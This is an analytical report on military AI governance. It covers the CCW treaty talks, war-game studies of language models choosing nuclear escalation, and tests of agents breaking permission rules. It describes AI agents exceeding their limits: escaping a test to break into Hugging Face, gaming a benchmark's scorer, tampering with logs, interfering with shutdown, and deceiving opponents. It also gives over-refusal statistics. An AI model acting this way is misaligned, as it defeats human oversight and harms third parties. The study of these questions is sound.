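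China's position is harder to establish. Its delegate welcomed the experts' report and supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, but asked only for a mandate that all sides could accept and did not say whether the rules should be binding. Five years earlier its ambassador, Li Song, had urged great powers to "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post. A Chinese position paper of 2018 defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban on them would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. To qualify, a weapon had to operate without any human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

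Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told reporters that China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China gives up little by abstaining while the United States and Russia are willing to block a treaty, so its abstention is weak evidence of what it would do if they dropped their opposition.

### How one state can block the rest

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any party can block a decision by objecting. When the review conference opened on 16 November 2026, Russia refused to approve the agenda because of a dispute over when observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, could speak. No other state supported Russia's demand, yet the conference could not begin its formal work.

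A simple model shows how requiring consensus affects the content of an agreement. Suppose governments place possible treaties on a scale from 0 (no new rule) to 10 (a complete ban), and each prefers whatever is closest to its own ideal. If 127 governments want 8 and one wants 2, a majority vote produces 8. Under consensus, the one government rejects anything above 4, because having no rule is only two points from its ideal. If its ideal is 0, it rejects every rule, and the others can get its agreement only by removing whatever it would have to obey.

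The November negotiations followed this pattern closely. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed talks on a binding agreement, and around 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and parts of his account are second-hand because the final talks were closed.

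The original plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. During Friday night "protocol" was changed to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

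The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both can be right, because the mandate does not rule out a protocol, but the same governments will be able to block one in 2028.

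### What a weapons treaty would cover

Most generative AI in armed forces does not fire anything, so the definition of a weapon largely determines how useful the treaty would be against unauthorised actions. In another United Nations transcript, the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the September definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. It covers a weapon if officers give it a category of target, such as tanks, and it finds the tanks by itself, but not if they identify a particular enemy formation and send the weapon to attack it.

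Applied to generative agents, the definition seems to have the following results, though governments have not settled the harder cases.

| What the agent does | Covered by the September definition? |
|---|---|
| Selects vehicles and attacks them with an armed drone | Yes |
| Recommends targets to an officer who decides | Probably not |
| Plans a campaign or reroutes fuel | No |
| Breaks into an enemy's computers | Probably not |

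The capability test is useful because an agent bought to manage supplies could become part of an autonomous weapon as soon as someone connected it to an armed drone, whatever the label on its contract. The model itself might not have changed, so inspectors would have to track its connections. France said that the report lacked provisions on the legal review of modified systems and on a system's ability to alter its own mission parameters. The second provision would have dealt directly with overreach.

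The definition leaves out the way American forces reportedly used AI in Iran. Hiebert cites press reports that they used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven system, to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles. A mistake in any of these tasks could send a bomb to the wrong building, but the model would not have selected and attacked the target by itself. OpenAI's head of national security defended her company's Pentagon contract by saying that its models would run only in the cloud and so could not go directly into weapons. Running only in the cloud would also tend to keep the models outside a weapons treaty, even if they influenced what the weapons attacked.

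Supporters could reply that the duty of human judgment is broader than the definition. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation every few seconds is hardly exercising judgment, and a treaty might forbid an attack approved this way even if the software only gave advice. This is the best argument that a weapons treaty could restrain decision support, but it depends on a strict reading of "judgment". Türkiye accepted the September text only on the understanding that it created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

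Even a demanding interpretation of human control would apply mainly to attacks. It would not stop an agent from sending a false warning to an ally or intruding into a foreign network without orders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no weapons. A convention on conventional weapons is also poorly suited to governing nuclear command. The voluntary texts cover a wider range of military AI, including decision support, but they do not bind governments, whereas a narrower treaty rule might.

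### A treaty without the great powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about these weapons must now work outside the CCW. In 2021 Stop Killer Robots suggested that willing states could make a treaty among themselves and put pressure on the rest, as states had done with landmines. They could also negotiate at the General Assembly, where a majority can act without Russia's consent. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned in September against leaving the CCW, because competing forums could deepen the divisions between states. South Korea said the work must include all the major states to be practical and effective.

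Hiebert quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned after the summit in Spain that negotiations on binding rules could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Armed forces are adopting AI quickly while diplomats concentrate on its dangers and possible limits. Armies may not follow rules that ignore how they use the technology.

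Hiebert instead responds to the same gap by calling for middle powers to write a code of conduct and preserve it until the leading military powers see its value. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, but saw this as a reason to start negotiating. A definition based on what a system can do may also stay useful longer than a list of current weapons.

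Horowitz's warning applies more to a treaty made outside the CCW. The majority could then adopt the Red Cross's two-part rule in full, but the treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or China unless they chose to join. Within the CCW, the states with the most advanced weapons take part in the negotiations and can remove any rule they consider impractical, so the greater danger is that the text will require too little of them.

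## Whether generative AI acts beyond its orders

Supporters of talks, sceptics and treaty advocates all assume that a military AI system might do something nobody ordered. Much of the evidence comes from war games that researchers have run with language models, and from an incident in July 2026 in which one company's AI agents left a test and broke into another company's computers. A model that launches a nuclear strike in a war game whose rules allow one has not disobeyed an order, although researchers sometimes cite these games as a sign that AI is hard to control. Its poor judgment would give a government good reason to keep it away from the arsenal, even if it always followed orders.

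### Games whose rules allowed nuclear war

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models by putting each in charge of all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could choose from 27 actions, including trade talks, cyberattacks and, if it had the weapons, a nuclear strike. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten times from a neutral start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack.

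The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4, so a conciliatory step scored −2, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear strike 60. Offsetting one nuclear strike would take 30 conciliatory steps. With GPT-3.5 the average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the neutral games, and no model's score fell significantly in any scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral games, and 7 per cent of those of the GPT-4 version without safety training. The reason given in one of that version's outputs was "We have it! Let's use it."

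The instructions described each model as a decision-maker for its country and listed nuclear attack among its options. The game had no superior who could forbid a nuclear attack. The researchers also gave some countries the aim of changing the world order, which built some conflict into even the neutral games. They presented their results as a proof of concept.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances. The table gives the share of those appearances in which the model went at least as far as each step.

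| Model | Tactical nuclear strike | Threat of strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column amounts to three cases, one for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing.

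The only unauthorised actions in these games came from a rule that Payne wrote. With a small probability, the game replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, to represent miscommunication, technical failure or an unauthorised action. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident. Payne writes in his main text that this rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. But in three footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. If the main text is right, GPT-5.2 was like a president whose forces exceeded his orders after he had already brought them very close to all-out war.

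The models also deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level it usually did more than it had announced. Claude had full authority and was deceiving an enemy, so this was not insubordination. At most it shows that these models can describe one plan and carry out another, which is a reason to check an agent's actions against independent records instead of relying on its own account.

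Models chose nuclear use far less often when answering single questions than when playing Payne's games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to advise governments in 151 scenarios, which they varied to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to each model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, between 8 and 22 per cent of the time.

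GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. Some of it arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). GPT-5.2 used them in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the stories, the deadlines and an opponent that was also escalating.

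Asking the same question again often changed the answer. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. The models broke no rule by being inconsistent, but a commander deciding whether to delegate to one cannot be sure it will repeat a good answer it gave in testing.

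A model's country of origin was a poor predictor of its advice. Of the eight models, GLM chose nuclear threats or strikes most often (23 per cent) and ERNIE least often (8 per cent), and both are Chinese. These results therefore give no reason to think that Chinese models as a group are more aggressive than American ones.

### The influence of the prompt

In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the country named in the prompt made a large difference to the models' choices. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They read a sample of the answers closely, and a quarter of those for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

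Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. When they said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

A short list of options can also make a model look more extreme than it would be in free conversation. The researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms control answers proposed to cooperate on certain conditions, whereas the original question had offered only cooperation or refusal. Most of the alternatives proposed in the escalation answers were close to an option already on the list.

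The experiments by Rivera, Payne and Jensen had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of advisers in the same crisis. On the first move, the human and simulated teams recommended rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI weapon. On the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon, which had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews.

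GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. Payne summarises this study as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the humans, which overstates these mixed results. Lamparth and colleagues say only that the models' responses can be more aggressive.

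One part of their experiment bears more directly on obedience. The president had given the teams three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. In games with these priorities, compared with games without them, GPT-3.5 was more likely to recommend firing on Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 was less likely to recommend holding fire until the president approved.

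The model may have been obeying the president, who had put American lives first, or it may have given the third priority no weight. Either way, an officer who added the priorities hoping to make the model more careful would have made it less careful. A model that interprets an order differently from the person who wrote it can exceed the order without any sign of defiance, and this is hard to foresee because the order looks sensible.

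### Tests with a rule to break

A test of obedience needs an instruction that the model could violate. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models to see whether agents would take catastrophic actions. In the main runs the agent had full authority to act, but if it asked for permission, the answer was always no. An agent that took catastrophic action without asking was therefore using authority it had, while one that asked, was refused and went ahead was overriding its superior.

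The researchers then made permission compulsory and ran GPT-4o 1,000 times in each scenario. They counted between zero and eight violations in each set of results, or at most 0.8 per cent. Even a scenario with no violations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, by the 3/n rule for trials without a failure.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites this study and the one by Rivera for similar results on the danger of escalation. It adds that agents in the later study disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. That finding matters more for unauthorised action, and the earlier study has no equivalent. But the low counts under compulsory permission suggest that a clear rule prevented nearly all violations by GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

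Whether a rate below 1 per cent is acceptable depends on how often the situation arises. If an armed force's agents faced such a choice 10,000 times a year, a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 80 violations. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, because the researchers built their scenarios to put agents under pressure. But agents work quickly and an armed force may have thousands of them, so they could face such choices far more than 10,000 times a year.

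The rule in this experiment was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. If the software that carried out the strike had required a code the agent did not have, the agent's attempts to break the rule would have failed. The experiment is therefore a good argument for enforcing rules outside the model, but weak evidence that an agent restricted in this way would cause a disaster.

In the shutdown tests that Dodge and Hochberg cite, as with GPT-4o, a small number of violations remained despite an explicit instruction. The OpenAI model interfered with its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when testers had told it to allow the shutdown. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent. The tasks and models differ too much to compare this figure directly with the one for GPT-4o.

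Other recent tests concern the law more than obedience. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and found what they call critical gaps. The rules of engagement are relevant here because they set out when soldiers may fire. But a model may answer a question about the rules correctly and still break them when acting as an agent, or answer incorrectly and still follow them.

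*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses 90 simulated conflicts to measure legal and moral risks in the choice of targets. An unlawful attack may still be authorised. An agent that bombs a hospital on a colonel's orders has followed an illegal order. But if the colonel orders it to hold fire and it hits an enemy tank, it has disobeyed him, even though the tank was a lawful target.

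A model can also fail by doing too little. *WARBENCH* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of military prompts in its tests and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 4.4 per cent. For a commander with a valid order, a refusal breaks the "always" half of the nuclear designers' always/never rule. A model's tendency to refuse was also a poor guide to how well it kept to the law when it did answer. Armed forces therefore have a reason to want models that refuse less, and OpenAI was running such models when the most serious of these incidents occurred.

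### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, including with a test called ExploitGym. The company had authorised its agents to attack the practice problems in the test, and ran them with reduced safeguards so that they would try. According to OpenAI, the agents then communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

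The agents had a legitimate task but overreached on a large scale by leaving the place where they were allowed to do it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July, compared with the nearly 700 that joined the break-in.

The company's own records contained earlier signs of trouble, as the contents of the technical report by OpenAI indicate.

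| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use a shared OpenAI system in unexpected ways to communicate |
| Early July | Agents compromise that system, which leads to an outage |
| 7–13 July | Period of the incident, including the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
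| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. An agent that uses a forbidden channel in May has already exceeded its limits, even if it does no harm. An organisation that treats such an event as a fault in the test will probably fix the channel and carry on testing.

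Hugging Face, the victim, caught and contained the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. Hugging Face could see from its logs what had happened, but not who owned the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before OpenAI came forward.

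OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days after the incident ended. The full report followed 36 days later. These delays did little harm to relations because the companies were on good terms, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Five days might be far too long for two armed forces in a crisis. The incident therefore supports one premise of the case for cooperation, that a victim may see the damage well before it can learn whether anyone ordered the attack.

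### Why the agents left the test

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would help them pass the test, and suggests that they may not have regarded this as cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also found no malicious intent and attributed the behaviour to the agents trying to solve the problem they had been assigned.

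Greenblatt's summary is less reassuring. The agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs. They may have been trying to hide what they had done or, if the scoring program used the logs, simply to influence the score. Neither explanation requires malice, but an agent that broke into a foreign network would still create a serious problem for its commander, even if it had only been trying to do its task well.

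The attempt to tamper with logs also suggests that records of an agent's actions may be unreliable. Investigators of a military incident would need records stored on a system that the agent could not reach, and a rival government would want some reason to believe that nobody else had altered them either.

Communication between the agents probably made the incident much larger. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a one-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out of its test environment, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). Usually one or two would get out, but if the agents shared a channel, one agent's discovery could reach all 1,200. Testing a single agent would miss this danger almost entirely.

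Agents that share a channel may also take direction from each other. If an agent joined the break-in at another agent's suggestion, it followed a source with no authority to give orders. That part of the incident would resemble a usurped command, although no human enemy had taken control.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They established a good deal about what the agents did, but it is harder to find out why the agents did it.

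The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The cause matters greatly to armed forces. If the misbehaviour came from the way this test was set up, a military user could avoid it by setting up its own systems differently. But if training had taught the model to pursue a high score by any available means, everyone who used that model would inherit the problem.

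### From laboratories to armed forces

Neither this breach nor the experiments involved an armed force's own system. The war games are the weaker guide to military use. In a game, a model loses nothing by starting a war, and a story about two nuclear powers on the brink lends itself to a dramatic ending. Rivera and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the models may have learned from scholarship that covers how countries escalate more than how they stop. Some of these influences also affect people who play war games, so comparing the models' rates of nuclear use with real history, as Payne does, may exaggerate how unusual the models are.

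An armed force would also choose its own instructions, tools and information. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently in a particular military system than it did in their tests. The difference could make it safer or more dangerous. A planning agent with fixed limits, overseen by an experienced officer, may never face choices like those in these games, while one with access to many other systems could exceed its orders in ways that the games' lists of 27 or 30 actions don't include.

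The Hugging Face breach is better evidence of disobedience because the agents crossed real limits and reached real computers. It is also more recent, and the models were among the most capable at the time. OpenAI says the main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was not on sale, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards. Someone might reasonably object that the attack was predictable, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and told the agents to attack things.

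But a military cyber unit would do much the same, because a model that refuses to attack when ordered is useless to it. In a cyber training range like the one for which the Chinese military sought DeepSeek, agents would practise on imitation targets under conditions quite similar to those at OpenAI, with real networks outside the range. The inference from the breach to military use is strongest for these agents. It is much weaker for a staff officer's chatbot that writes award citations, or for a weapon that can only fly to an area and attack a radar.

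Military networks are often better separated from the internet than commercial ones, and armed forces may give fewer people and programs access to them. That would have made this breach harder. But OpenAI's report describes its test environment as secure, so commanders who say the same about their own networks should be able to explain how they know. An agent that got through might reach systems that matter more than a model-sharing platform, such as those that route fuel or pass on air-defence warnings.

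Soldiers also exceed their orders, and none of these experiments measured how often people would break the same rules. A violation rate of 0.8 per cent would be alarming for a nuclear launch crew, but a tired clerk who must get a signature for every change to a stock list might break that rule more often. Violations by AI agents may also be less independent than violations by clerks, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and the agents at OpenAI shared what they found.

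The public learned of the break-in within days because the victim was a company that chose to disclose it. A military victim might keep quiet to avoid revealing a weakness, and the owner of the agents would have even more reason to do so. The number of known military cases is therefore a poor guide to how many have happened.

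## Whether human approval costs military advantage

One remedy for AI agents exceeding their orders is to have a person approve their actions. Approval takes time, and a government that expects the delay to lose battles will be reluctant to accept it. Which of the earlier payoff tables is accurate therefore depends on how much military advantage is lost to the delay, and this seems to vary greatly between military tasks.

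American officers argue for speed in a new edition of their targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the military approved it in April 2026 without telling the public. A human now initiates each action, but the doctrine envisages future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also tells officers to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, since the official was talking about the present and the doctrine about future systems.

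### How much time a decision allows

Requiring human approval causes no military disadvantage when there is time for it. Suppose a warship's radar detects a sea-skimming missile 28 kilometres away, about the farthest the curve of the earth allows. At one kilometre per second, the missile arrives in 28 seconds. If the ship needs 18 seconds to track it and get an interceptor to it, a person has ten seconds to decide. If the missile flew at 300 metres per second, the person would have 75 seconds. A trained officer can probably approve one shot in ten seconds, but not a dozen shots at missiles arriving together.

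The captain can avoid this problem by switching on an automatic defence when the ship enters dangerous waters. A person with authority still decides, but hours earlier and for a whole class of targets. The captain gains from this whether or not the enemy requires human approval, because an incoming missile flies just as fast whether a person or a machine ordered its launch. This creates little conflict between the two states, however, since an interceptor that works properly destroys only missiles. The enemy has little reason to demand that the captain give up the defence, except that it might hit something else.

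That danger is greatest in peacetime. Suppose the ship's software wrongly identifies one friendly or civilian aircraft in 1,000 as hostile and never misses a real attacker. If there is one attacker among 10,000 peacetime flights, the software will raise about 11 alarms, ten of them false. If half of the 10,000 aircraft are hostile, as in a war, it will raise about 5,005 alarms, only five of them false. Human approval is therefore much more useful in peacetime, when there are also few enough alarms for people to check. This is a good argument for Colin Kahl's proposal to promise human decisions in peacetime encounters but not in wartime.

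In drone combat, the main problem is often a lost connection. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Both armies jam the radio links that control them. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that this jamming makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. But a drone can cross a jammed area to hit a tank that its operator has already picked out, and in that case human approval has not reduced military advantage.

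Requiring human approval for each attack puts an army at a disadvantage when nobody knows in advance what a drone will find. A drone sent to look for supply trucks behind a front where communications are jammed cannot receive approval, so it returns without attacking. Each army would gain by dropping the requirement whatever the other did, but both would face more mistaken attacks if both dropped it. This could well be a prisoner's dilemma. When drones fight other drones, speed matters mainly relative to the opponent's. That is closer to an assurance game, in which each army would keep the requirement if it expected the other to do so.

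Some decisions in cyber defence must also be made within seconds. A hostile program can spread between computers faster than an officer can read a warning, so the defender's software has to be able to disconnect a computer immediately. If the software is wrong, someone loses access to their e-mail for an hour. Breaking into the attacker's network in return is much more dangerous, but it can usually wait, because it does not undo the damage. The exception is when the defender could stop an attack still in progress by disabling a foreign server. Breaking in also requires knowing who the attacker is, and Hugging Face could not tell from its logs whose agents had broken into its systems.

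Most decisions about whole operations allow hours or days. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting and assessing it takes up part of that time, so a president may have only minutes to respond. That is very little time for such a decision, but a person can still make it.

### Perimeter and the fear of losing the chance to retaliate

States have loosened human control over nuclear weapons when they feared that an enemy could kill everyone entitled to order retaliation. Eisenhower responded to this fear by giving his commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. British prime ministers write a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only if the government appears to have been destroyed.

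The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went on duty in 1985. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, described it publicly in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership could switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but kept the crew. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty.

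Perimeter relaxed one kind of control, since the final decision could fall to junior officers with no living superior. But it may have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, argued that a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

How much military advantage a government gives up by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch depends on whether its weapons, and somebody able to order their use, would survive an attack. A government that is confident they would survive loses little by waiting. If it came to believe that AI-assisted cyberattacks could cut off its leaders before they gave an order, it would have a reason to delegate launch decisions to commanders or machines. The proposals by Kahl and Jiang to leave nuclear command systems alone would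 therefore also reduce the military disadvantage of human control.

### American rules for American forces

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave the people in charge of autonomous weapons "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023) notes in an annotated copy that this phrase is unchanged from the earlier version, and the Arms Control Association complains that the Pentagon has never clarified what "appropriate" means. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A captain who switches on an automatic missile defence after considering the risks has arguably exercised the required judgment.

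Lawfare, a legal website, explains that the directive bans no weapons and only determines which ones need extra review, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon thought it banned some. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

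These officials check that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask the operator for instructions. Tests must also show, before the weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to its algorithms requires a new review. This requirement could matter a great deal for weapons that use generative AI, because developers release new models every few months and officials would have to decide whether each replacement was a substantial change.

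| System | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes, twice, unless exempt below |
| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised automatic defence of a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack | No |
| Supervised automatic defence of a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel | No |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
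| Autonomous cyber capability | The directive does not apply |
| Agent that plans or manages supplies | The directive does not apply |

The automatic defences are exempt only if they attack equipment, such as missiles and drones, and an operator can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive's definition of minimising failures also allows for the needs of combat, because it rules out reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Nuclear weapon designers face the same conflict in their always/never rule.

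The exemptions for missile defence fit the argument about speed fairly well, since they apply where a response is needed within seconds. The exclusion of cyber capabilities is much wider than the need for speed can justify. It covers both a program that disconnects an infected computer in a second and one that spends months working its way into a foreign power station. Other rules govern who may order a cyber operation. But perhaps the most likely serious accident is an AI agent exceeding its orders on a foreign network, and that agent would not have gone through this directive's review.

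The directive is also due to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which is very close to requiring that they take no unauthorised actions. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as speeding up the adoption of AI while ensuring that systems are "robust, steerable, controllable".

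Those writing the update face a disagreement over terms. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. That would probably bring some decision-support systems under weapons rules for the first time.

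Congress has adopted a more specific policy for nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 provides that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. The armed forces lose little military advantage by following it as long as their submarines can survive a first strike.

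### Faster forces and slower offices

On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and AI, to be led by a four-star officer. He argued that war was changing faster than "the process to support it". The command is still a proposal, with a target date of 1 October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it without Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate committee has included a similar command in its defence bill. On 30 November, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the work in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

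Much of the delay that Hegseth complains about occurs in offices long before any battle. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on defences against drones that he signed two days before the announcement. Under the memo, lawyers should complete their review of a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not change the rules on using these defences in operations.

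An army can buy and test drones much faster without letting them fire on their own. Many of the gains that reformers attribute to autonomy may come from cheaper equipment and less paperwork. But testers have less time in a faster review to find the faults that would make human approval necessary.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

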